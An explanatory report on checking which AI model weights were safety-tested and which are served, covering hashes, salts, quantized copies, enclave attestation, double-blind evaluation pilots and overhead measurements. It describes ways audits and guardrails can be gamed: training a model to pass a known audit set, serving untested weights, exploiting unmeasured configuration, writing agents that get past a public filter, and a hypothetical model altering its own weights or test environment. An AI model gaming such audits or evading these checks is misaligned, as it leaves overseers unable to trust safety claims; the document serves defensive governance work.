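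The hash is useful because it binds the developer to one set of weights. An auditor with confidential access to the weights can recompute the hash and, as Luck and colleagues mention, sign the commitment. After an accident, a court could order the developer to hand over the weights, and an expert could check whether they are the ones named in the system card. An enclave could also hash the weights as it loads them and report the result without anyone seeing the file. A match shows that the file is the one the developer hashed, but not that the safety tests ran on it or that users' requests go to it.

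A developer acting in bad faith could commit to several models and later open whichever suits it. This isn't possible if every signed statement names a snapshot and the log has only one hash for each snapshot. The developer could also refuse to open the commitment or say that it has lost the file. Cryptography can't prevent that, so a regulator would have to treat failure to open a commitment as a violation in itself.

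It also matters whether the developer commits to a model before or after learning the audit questions. Luck and colleagues studied a developer that learns the questions first. By forging training data, they produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit set and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, and the certified model was the deployed model. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

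Their attacks target tests of accuracy, fairness and privacy, but a developer that had seen an auditor's harmful requests could presumably train a model to refuse those and little else. The remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model and its training. A dated hash makes part of this easy to enforce, because the developer can log the hash before the auditor chooses the questions. The auditor needs new questions for the next model, since the developer has seen the old ones.

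### What a hash gives away, and when to add a salt

An ordinary hash doesn't strictly hide a file's contents, because the same file always gives the same hash and anyone can test a guess. Nobody can guess a trillion numbers, so a rival would learn nothing about the weights from the root. But anyone who already has a file can check whether it matches the root. A thief could use this to prove to a buyer that a stolen copy is genuine and complete. Outsiders could also discover that a company was selling an unmodified open model as its own, or that two products share their weights, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do, and the public might well consider those discoveries beneficial.

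A full manifest reveals more than the root hash. Its file sizes give a good estimate of the number of parameters, which makers of closed models often keep secret, and its shard hashes show which parts changed between versions. A developer worried about rivals should therefore publish only the root hash.

It can also add a salt, a random string $\rho$ of, say, 256 bits, and publish

$$c = H(\rho \| r)$$

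instead of $r$. The developer stores $\rho$ and gives it to whoever is entitled to check the file. Without $\rho$, the thief can no longer prove that the copy is genuine, but a whistleblower can't either. A developer that loses $\rho$ can't open its own commitment. For weights alone, the salt seems optional.

A developer that wants its hash to cover the system prompt and filter settings as well as the weights needs to add a salt. Prompts are short, so an outsider who had extracted most of one could try variants against an unsalted hash until one matched. *Sable* would need a hiding commitment for closed models for a more basic reason, which is that a provider serving one with the current system would end up publishing the model.

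### Rounded and rearranged copies

Companies often quantize the weights of the models they serve, that is, round them to fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the 2 TB model shrinks to 500 GB plus scaling factors, which changes every shard and therefore the root. Even if all the numbers stay the same, splitting the weights into eight shards rather than four gives a different root. A developer could therefore publish the correct hash of the file it tested and, in good faith, serve weights that don't match it.

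A reasonable fix for rearranged copies is to hash the arrays of numbers inside the files, in an agreed order, rather than the files themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a suitable method, which cuts each array into fixed-size chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the accelerator chips that run the model, and hashes the results together. The paper's system uses this method for states recorded during training, but it also suits weights, since they are arrays too. Everyone would have to use the same chunk size and order, because the final hash depends on both.

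Rounded copies contain different numbers from the original, so each needs its own hash. CoSAI requires a new signature for every retrained, fine-tuned or quantized copy and proposes, as a later stage, chains of signatures that link each copy to its parent. If the developer also publishes its rounding program, an auditor with access to the original weights can run the program on them and check whether the output has the listed hash. A match would show that the rounded copy came from the tested weights without extra training.

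It wouldn't show that the two behave alike, and for that the developer has to run the safety tests on both. A system card might then contain a table like this one for an invented model:

| Served format | Root hash (shortened) | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, as trained | `7c1e…` | 96.2% |
| 8-bit | `b409…` | 96.0% |
| 4-bit | `53fa…` | 94.1% |

To measure the gap between two formats to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and a refusal rate $p$ near 96.2%, the developer needs about

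$$n \approx 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}800$$

requests for each format, or fewer if it gives both the same requests and compares them pair by pair. With samples of that size, the 8-bit copy is close enough to the original for most purposes. The 4-bit copy clearly refuses less often, so nobody should quote 96.2% for it. A developer would probably run its slower studies with human experts on one format only and say which.

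Two recent systems try to avoid needing a separate hash for every format. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits only to its full-precision model and, while answering users, records some intermediate results for random audits. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a "quasi-geometric" commitment that would let a later checker link a related set of weights to a published fingerprint. Such a fingerprint could help trace where a model came from, but it would be a poor basis for applying a safety result to a near copy, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while barely changing the weights.

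### What hosts disclose about precision

Most hosts don't give the format. Abraham and Bucknall name Groq, Fireworks AI, Replicate, AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex AI as hosts that don't, and Together AI is the exception.

A September 2026 copy of Together AI's *Available models* lists 18 chat models and has a column for their quantization. The column gives a four-bit format for eight of them and an eight-bit format for four, and is blank for the other six, including Kimi K3. A little over a year earlier, in July 2025, models with "Turbo" in their names ran at eight bits, those with "Lite" ran at four, and all others ran at their full 16 bits, according to Together AI's *Chat Models*. A four-bit label doesn't prove that the host compressed the model, since some developers release their weights in such a format.

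The label narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify a specific file, because two programs can round the same weights to four bits and produce different numbers. Together AI sometimes gives a more exact name than the developer does. Its table lists `DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731`, which includes the release date, whereas DeepSeek offered that release under the existing name `deepseek-v4-flash`.

Replicate comes closest to serving models by hash. Most models on its site come from users, and a program calls one of these by its name followed by a 64-character version ID (Replicate, *Community models*). A change to the weights, the code or the supporting software appears as a new version (Replicate, *Model versions*). Abraham and Bucknall report that the ID is a hash of the content and that old versions stay available. They call it the strongest way they found to fix a snapshot, and write that an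 evaluator who recorded the ID could later verify that the served copy is bit-for-bit identical. This slightly overstates what the evaluator can verify, because they can request the same version again but have to trust that Replicate is running it.

The scheme also leaves out many of the best-known models on the site. Replicate itself maintains more than 100 "official" models, which programs call without specifying a version. In *Official models*, Replicate promises to keep them "up to date with the latest version", but a safety claim needs to refer to a version that doesn't change.

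### Who signs and who publishes

The tools for signing open models have been ready since April 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing library. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built it. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format as a standard. The format keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model, and it works with Sigstore or a company's own keys.

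NVIDIA is the main adopter. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and users can check a download with one command and NVIDIA's public certificate. HiddenLayer reports that Google's model library Kaggle is also adopting the standard.

The signed models in the catalogue include a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published these files. A user would need evidence from Meta to check whether it released the same weights. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and release.

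No developer of closed models appears to publish a hash of its weights. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing comparable to Replicate's version IDs at any of the nine developers they studied, and there is no sign that one has started since. Lack of expertise can't be the reason, because the people behind the CoSAI paper include an editor from Google, a workstream lead from Cohere and a committee co-chair from Anthropic, all of which have closed models. Hashing takes half an hour of computing, so developers are more likely put off by the number of formats in use, and perhaps by lawyers, since a published hash mainly helps people who want to hold the developer to its claims.

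### The authenticity field in the EU form

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes the *Model Documentation Form*, which mentions hashes. The Code's transparency chapter dates from 10 July 2025, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. Developers that sign up to it agree to keep the form up to date for each model. The form's "Model authenticity" field is for "Evidence that establishes the provenance and authenticity of the model", with two examples: "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" and, for hosted models, "the URL endpoint in the case of a service". The field ends with the words "where available".

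The form suggests a hash for models whose files the developer distributes, but anyone with those files could compute the hash themselves. For a closed model, the developer can enter the web address to which programs send their requests, which stays the same even when the weights change. The "Model name" field doesn't solve this problem, because its example of a unique identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B", which gives a generation and a size but no date or file version.

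The public doesn't see what developers enter in the authenticity field of the *Model Documentation Form*. The field is marked for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not for companies that build on the model. The authorities receive the information only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose, and they have to keep it confidential. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code also exempts free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Many of the developers that could most easily supply a hash therefore don't have to fill in the form. The AI Office could still ask the makers of closed models for a salted hash, since the form gives a web address only as an example, but a developer can answer that it has none because the field applies only "where available".

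## Running safety tests inside attested hardware

A published hash identifies a file of weights, but it doesn't show that the developer ran its safety tests on that file. An auditor could run the tests instead, but developers rarely hand over their weights, and an auditor who sends test questions through the developer's API reveals them to the developer. An enclave lets the test run without either side showing its files to the other. Each side sends in its files encrypted, a program that both have approved runs the test, and the hardware signs a report that identifies the program.

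### From a key in the chip to a signed report

As Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the enclave starts, it *measures* its software, which means that it hashes each layer before running it. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system and then starts it, the operating system does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the application. One common way to combine the hashes is

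$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(L_k))$$

where $L_k$ is the $k$-th layer. The final value $m$ depends on every layer, so replacing a single library changes it.

The hardware then signs a report

$$A = (m, d, \sigma)$$

in which $\sigma$ is a signature over both the measurement $m$ and $d$, some data that the software inside the enclave supplies. One item in $d$ is usually a public key that the enclave has just generated. Whoever encrypts a file with that key knows that only the measured software can read it.

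The string $m$ becomes informative if the software has reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same bits and therefore the same measurement. An auditor can compile the code itself or rely on somebody it trusts to do so. A single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different value.

Before sending anything secret, the verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and that $m$ equals the expected value. The report must also contain a random number the verifier has just sent, because otherwise the report could be an old one.

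AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so an enclave that covers only the main processor would leave the weights exposed in the GPU's memory. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, recent data-centre GPUs extend the enclave, which lets a verifier check the GPU's state too.

The measurement covers the software that the enclave loaded at the start, but not necessarily the weights, which often arrive later through the encrypted channel. For the report to identify the model, the measured software has to hash the weights itself and put the result in $d$. Otherwise, the report shows only that approved software tested some model, which could be any model the developer chose to load.

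### Whom the auditor still has to trust

Trask and colleagues claim that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave's protection, so enclaves still require some trust in those companies. The need for collusion is reassuring when the two are separate companies with no stake in the audit, but less so with Amazon's Nitro enclaves, where Amazon both runs the cloud and vouches for the hardware.

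The chip maker supplies the lowest layers of software, which are closed-source, so nobody else can rebuild them. A verifier can at least reject versions that are too old. These layers are also the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one victim.

Above those layers, the auditor relies on the people who wrote and reviewed the software. If the software includes a remote-login program, an administrator can log in and change the code after the chip has signed an accurate report. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote login, and even support for a keyboard and screen. Bugs are harder to exclude. Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out that a report made at launch doesn't reveal an attack that corrupts the program's memory later. Researchers have also broken the hardware protections several times.

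### Attestable Audits and its certificate

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) proposes a two-stage process, in which an enclave first proves what an audit found and another later proves that a customer is using the audited system. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a full protocol and built a prototype. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code and the dataset. The rest happens in three enclaves:

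1. **Preparation**, which is optional. The developer sends in its model $M$, encrypted. The enclave rounds the weights to get a smaller model $M_q$, hashes both, and publishes a signed statement that $M_q$ came from $M$.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends in $M_q$, and the auditor sends in the audit code $AC$ and the dataset $AD$. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, so that nothing either side has supplied can interfere with the hashing. It then publishes a single overall result $R$ with a certificate.
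3. **Use.** The enclave downloads the earlier certificates, and the developer loads the model. If its hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, users can send prompts, and each answer comes with a signed statement that links the weights, the prompt, the answer and $R$.

The certificate from the audit is an ordinary attestation in which

$$d = \{H(M_q),\ H(AC),\ H(AD),\ R\}$$

The certificate establishes that software with measurement $m$ ran this test on these weights and got this result. The software includes the temperature and the maximum answer length, so the certificate also fixes these settings, which a system card would otherwise have to state. However, readers see only hashes of them unless the auditor publishes the code.

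The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train a model to pass them in the way that Luck and colleagues demonstrated. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the certificate to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The certificate would also reveal honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

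The pseudocode for the audit has a flaw that would let a cheat put a better score beside a genuine certificate. The enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not $R$, which it publishes separately. This is probably an oversight, since the certificate does bind $R$ according to the paper's text, and the listing has at least one other slip (it recovers the auditor's key from the developer's message). Implementers can fix the flaw by adding $R$ to the signed data.

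A harder problem is that a developer may have the small model audited and then deploy the large one. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit of $M_q$ a valid approximation, but the signed statement proves only that $M_q$ was derived from the large model. They tested how rounding affects behaviour on 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of their model gave toxic answers to 10, 12 and 11 prompts respectively. That is encouraging, but with samples this small, a standard significance test would miss a doubling of the rate from 2% to 4% about half the time.

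### What the prototype cost to run

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. Nitro enclaves didn't support GPUs, so the model ran on ordinary processors, with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: ToxicChat, the multiple-choice test MMLU, and XSum, which tests summarising. They also ran the same prompts in three set-ups without an enclave, one of which used a GPU and 16-bit weights.

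| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English in these tests. At the speeds in the table, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and a little over eight minutes on the GPU.

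Running the benchmarks in the prototype's enclave cost about 48 times as much as running them on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7 times in their conclusion, but that is the ratio for four ordinary cores without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12).

The enclave's protections account for very little of this difference. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost twice as much per hour because part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave, which meant renting a larger machine. The rest of the difference comes from running without a GPU, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost on newer hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expected perhaps a fivefold overhead with GPU enclaves, and later measurements are far lower.

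The paper also suggests running the same audit in enclaves from several hardware makers, so that readers can choose which report to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result as real, but it weakens secrecy, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model's weights or the audit questions.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cautions that, under its own proposal, developers may change their models more often than anyone audits them. A cheaper enclave doesn't solve this problem, because an old certificate doesn't cover changed weights and each update would need a new audit.

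### Audits with several distrustful parties

Attestable Audits handles one developer and one auditor, but real audits can involve more parties. For example, one organisation might own the weights, a second might have written the questions, and a third might have a secret model for grading the answers. Each wants to keep its part hidden from the other two, but the score depends on all three parts.

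*Cove*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that earlier work usually rebuilds the chain of trust for every new combination of parties and files. Engineers following that practice would write a new protocol for this case, then another if a fourth party joined. The paper instead proposes a framework of reusable attested computations, which are joined in multiple stages to form an audit. In the example, one stage could produce the model's answers and certify which weights and questions were used, and the next could accept only certified answers for grading. The final certificate would then be traceable to all three secret inputs.

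*Cove* describes three applications: serving a model with proof of its capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and "bilateral capability verification", in which two parties presumably check claims about each other's models. The code is open-source and runs on TDX, Intel's enclave technology, through a commercial cloud. The end-to-end demonstration covers the confidential benchmark.

A related system, *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), issues certificates that third parties can verify, covering confidential models, datasets and software. The certificates can also include facts about a particular run that nobody could reproduce later, such as its location and energy use.

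Both systems could save auditors a good deal of engineering, but the parties would still have to agree on what the audit should measure. The practical trials suggest that reaching that agreement takes most of the time.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first of these trials in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe putting GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset into an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, stood in for Anthropic's secret ones. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

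The trial protected no actual secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives this as the reason for another attempt. On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot with OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. The partners describe the pilot in a technical report, *Double Blind Evals*.

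The pilot was meant to keep test questions out of training data. A model that has seen the questions can get a high score it doesn't deserve. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has seen the exam paper. "Double-blind" means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

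The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model small enough to run on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Singapore's institute ran a separate private set of prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

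OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the procedure. One party starts the enclave but gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off. Both parties request the signed report, upload their encrypted files and code, and approve each other's code. The enclave runs the test and releases the result only after these steps.

Approving code is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and black out the rest. The software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident, without reading every line, that its prompts won't leak.

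Google's code didn't meet this standard. It uses proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering for the pilot, so nobody outside Google could check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up.

The verification had weaknesses too. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it bit for bit. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, even though Google owned the model and ran the cloud. This falls well short of the ideal in the same paper, where each participant verifies the report independently. The pilot is still a real improvement on a contractual promise not to keep logs, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would have reason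 to want an independent verifier.

### Whether the overhead is under 5%

Trask and colleagues write that the system operates with less than 5% computing overhead. They didn't measure this in the pilot but took the figure from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's technical blog. It may be about right for ordinary inference, though other tests have found higher overhead.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that confidential computing adds little overhead to computation inside the GPU. The bottleneck is the encrypted traffic between the GPU and the main processor, so the overhead depends on how often the two communicate.

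Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, audited GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave's protection added 6.7% to the time for ordinary inference, and 33.4% when the auditors attached a tool that copies out the model's internal activity as it runs. Both work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclaves, so they have an interest in low figures, but they explain the increase convincingly.

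Generating one token takes hundreds of operations on the GPU. Normally, the serving software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. The auditors' tool can't read anything during a replay, so the main processor has to send each operation separately across the encrypted link. In another test, switching off the recordings raised the overhead from 11.1% to 33.1%, and attaching the tool raised it to 38.3%.

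These percentages leave out the larger slowdown from switching off the recordings, which made the model in that test about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. An auditor who wants to look inside a model will face most of that slowdown on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better design could keep the recordings for the parts of the model that the auditor isn't examining.

The eight-GPU run is promising for auditing larger models, because in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on enclaves.

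Trask and colleagues, who ran the pilot, name legal agreements, code review and coordination as the main bottleneck rather than speed, much as in the 2024 trial. Participants in that trial wanted something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website, but two years later this was still a future goal.

### Which Gemini the auditors tested

The pilot did not establish that AVERI and Singapore's institute tested the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that Google's customers use. Trask and colleagues say the uncompressed weights streamed into the enclave as it started up, but they report no hash of the weights and no version string beyond the model's name. Nothing in their account connects the copy in the enclave to the public Gemini endpoint, and they don't say whether the test included the public service's filters or system prompt. They also don't publish any scores, so there is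 not yet a safety claim to tie to a version.

The pilot protected the secrecy of the prompts and the weights, as intended, under the trust assumptions that the partners accepted. It didn't prove that the tested model was the served model, though there is no sign that Google loaded a different one. Even a complete check that the hidden code sends nothing out wouldn't prove this, since code that leaks nothing can still run any weights.

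Trask and colleagues speculate that the same hardware could one day contain a dangerous model during testing. They write that if the model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the procedure they describe wouldn't halt the machine, because the enclave measures each layer as it loads, and later changes to its memory don't alter that measurement. The pilot also reported no weight hash that could stop matching. Detecting such changes would require a separate system that keeps checking while the model runs.

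Recording which model the enclave tested would be much easier. The measured software could hash the weights as they arrive and put the result in the signed report, as in Attestable Audits. At 1 GB per second, hashing a model that fits on one 80 GB GPU would take less than 90 seconds. Google could then publish the hash, salted if it prefers, beside the score and the snapshot's identifier. Someone outside Google would also need to verify the report, since a hash that only Google has checked adds little to Google's word. Customers could compare the published hash with the model they are using only if the machines serving them also report which weights they have loaded.

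## Attesting the model that answers users

Including the weights in a serving machine's attestation report is awkward because the enclave takes its measurement at launch, before the serving program loads the weights. The program then reads hundreds of gigabytes of weights from a disk that may belong to someone the user doesn't trust.

### How Modelwrap puts the weights in the report

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in enclaves, published its solution, Modelwrap, in February. When the enclave launches, it measures the hash that the weights should have and the program that will check the weights against that hash.

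1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face at one exact revision, arranges the files in a standard way and writes them to a read-only disk image.
2. It cuts the image into blocks of 4 KB, hashes each block and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes. The root is the public commitment.
3. Tinfoil puts the root on the kernel command line, a line of settings that the core of the operating system receives as it starts. The launch measurement covers this line and therefore the root.
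4. As the serving program reads the weights, a standard Linux component called dm-verity checks every block against the root. If a block has changed, the program gets an error instead of the data.
5. The user's client checks the signed report, including the root, before it sends a request.

Checking a signature on the whole file once would be simpler, but a malicious host could then alter the disk after the check and before the program reads it.

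The tree adds little to the size of the image. A hash takes 32 bytes, so one 4 KB block holds 128 of them. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, which need four levels of hashes, and the extra storage is

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \dots \approx \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB open model, and has to do this only once per version. Checking the blocks with dm-verity makes loading from a fast disk about 80% slower, so a two-minute load would take a little over three and a half minutes. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity doesn't slow the model's answers.

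Anyone can check a public model by running Modelwrap on the same revision and comparing roots. Users of a closed model can't do this, but they can tell that they are getting the same weights every time. If the developer published the root in the model's system card, users could also look for it in the attestation report without seeing the weights. The developer would have to publish the root of the Modelwrap disk image, because a hash of the original files would not match.

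Tinfoil has an interest in this design looking sound, but outsiders can check much of it because Modelwrap is open source, dm-verity is part of Linux, and the roots for public models are reproducible. The timings come only from Tinfoil. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes Tinfoil's enclaves in a way that is consistent with the company's own account. She wrote the post during a governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but she relied heavily on the companies' own publications, so her agreement isn't an independent test.

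Tinfoil also calls the result a "runtime guarantee", but the guarantee covers only what the program reads from that disk. dm-verity can't stop the program from fetching other weights over a network or changing the weights once they are in memory. The rest of the measured software has to prevent both, and someone has to read that software to be sure that it does.

### One report or a signature on every answer

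The client doesn't need a new report for each question. It uses the public key in the first report to set up an encrypted channel, so if the host diverts a later request to another machine, that machine can't read the request. While the channel lasts, every answer comes from the software described in the report.

This convinces the user but nobody else, because a user could invent an answer and claim it came through the channel. Settling a dispute requires the enclave to sign each answer together with the request, as it does in *Attestable Audits*.

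*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a record for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. The enclave would sign a bundle containing a hash of the submission as it arrived, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, the measurement of the model and the scoring rubric, the time, and the output. An appeals body could then confirm that the agency had used the approved model and rubric on the right document, without the agency having to reveal either to applicants. Bicakci adds that the record wouldn't certify that the decision was a good one.

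### What else the report has to cover

If the report identifies only the weights, a developer can change most of the configuration without changing the root. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same one, and so would GPT-4o before and after OpenAI's emergency change to its system prompt. A complete report would also have to cover:

- the system prompt;
- the filters, both their code and their own weights, because otherwise the operator could switch a filter off or replace it with a weaker one;
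- the routing code;
- the start-up settings of the serving program, which can shorten the text the model takes into account, or round the weights as they load even though every block on the disk was correct.

Gloria Z thinks gaps of this kind are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an operator can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service by the security company Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and startup arguments can change what a program does. Measuring a program also doesn't prove that it runs, since the image can contain a filter that nothing ever calls.

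As Gloria Z describes it, Tinfoil puts the hash of a configuration file on the kernel command line. A small boot program runs first and enforces the configuration. It also collects attestations from the GPUs, which are separate devices with their own keys, and adds the results to the report.

For safety claims it would help to list the parts separately:

$$d = \{R_{\text{weights}},\ H(\text{prompt}),\ H(\text{filters}),\ H(\text{router}),\ H(\text{settings})\}$$

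A single combined hash shows a reader only that something has changed. A list of separate hashes could show that the weights were the ones tested and the filters were new, so the reader could judge the old results accordingly. The hash of a secret prompt would need a salt.

A router outside the enclave does little harm, since the client rejects any machine with the wrong measurement. But a service may also deliberately pass requests to another model, as Anthropic does with some flagged requests for Fable 5.1. A hash alone is not enough in that case, so the measured router must also check the second machine's attestation, and the signed answer must identify the model that wrote it.

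### Attesting only the filter

A company that builds an AI agent on someone else's model can attest its own safeguards, even though it can't attest the model. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They designed it for cases where a negligent or malicious developer advertises an open-source filter and then skips or misconfigures it.

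The enclave first loads and measures a public program that contains the filter and handles all input and output. The enclave then loads the developer's private agent, including its prompt, as a secret input, so the measurement doesn't cover it. When a user asks for proof, the enclave signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the answer. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time.

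A test of the system used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and an Amazon Nitro enclave as the hardware. Running the filter and writing the answers took between 25% and 38% longer than without the enclave, though the times varied a lot between requests. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because everything in a Nitro enclave has to fit in memory.

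The title includes "(Not)" because a valid proof shows that a filter ran, but not that it caught everything unsafe. One of the two filters Jin and colleagues tested was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A malicious developer can also study the public filter, write an agent that gets past it, and then show customers the proof. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the system as a proof of safety. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the filter entirely, so they suggest restricting the private part to text that the enclave doesn't execute.

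The set-up of their experiment leaves another gap, because Llama Guard itself didn't run in the enclave. The measured code sent text to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, just as it sent other requests to GPT-5.1. The proof shows that the code called the stated services, but the user has to trust those services to run the right models. An 8-billion-parameter filter is small enough to run in a GPU enclave, where something like Modelwrap could attest its weights too.

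### What serving from enclaves costs

In measurements from 2026, confidential computing reduced GPU throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, and much of the variation came from the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, but they ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and then off, and they report the bad results as well as the good ones.

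They found two separate costs. The first is a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the main processor gives the GPU a piece of work, because the instruction has to cross an encrypted channel. In one test, the widely used serving program vLLM generated text for eight requests at once and issued about 185 instructions per step. That adds

$$185 \times 12.25\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

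to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 ms. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, or by a third. The delay is the same however many requests share the step, so it matters less on a busy server. Recording the instructions and replaying them together removes most of it.

The other slowdown occurs when a model is spread over several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Encrypting this traffic reduces the bandwidth between them by 10% to 18%. Better software can't remove that loss, but it barely slows a model that spends little of its time on such exchanges. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, an open model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200 GPUs and lost about 3% of throughput. On four GPUs they lost 1.5% and kept 94% of the eight-GPU speed.

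In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla company, got less encouraging results on a single older GPU in Google's cloud. They report throughput "drops" of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divided by the slower figure. Relative to normal operation, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. The published percentages are still useful as the proportion of extra machines a host would need to serve the same traffic.

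| Tested by | GPUs | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | mostly about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
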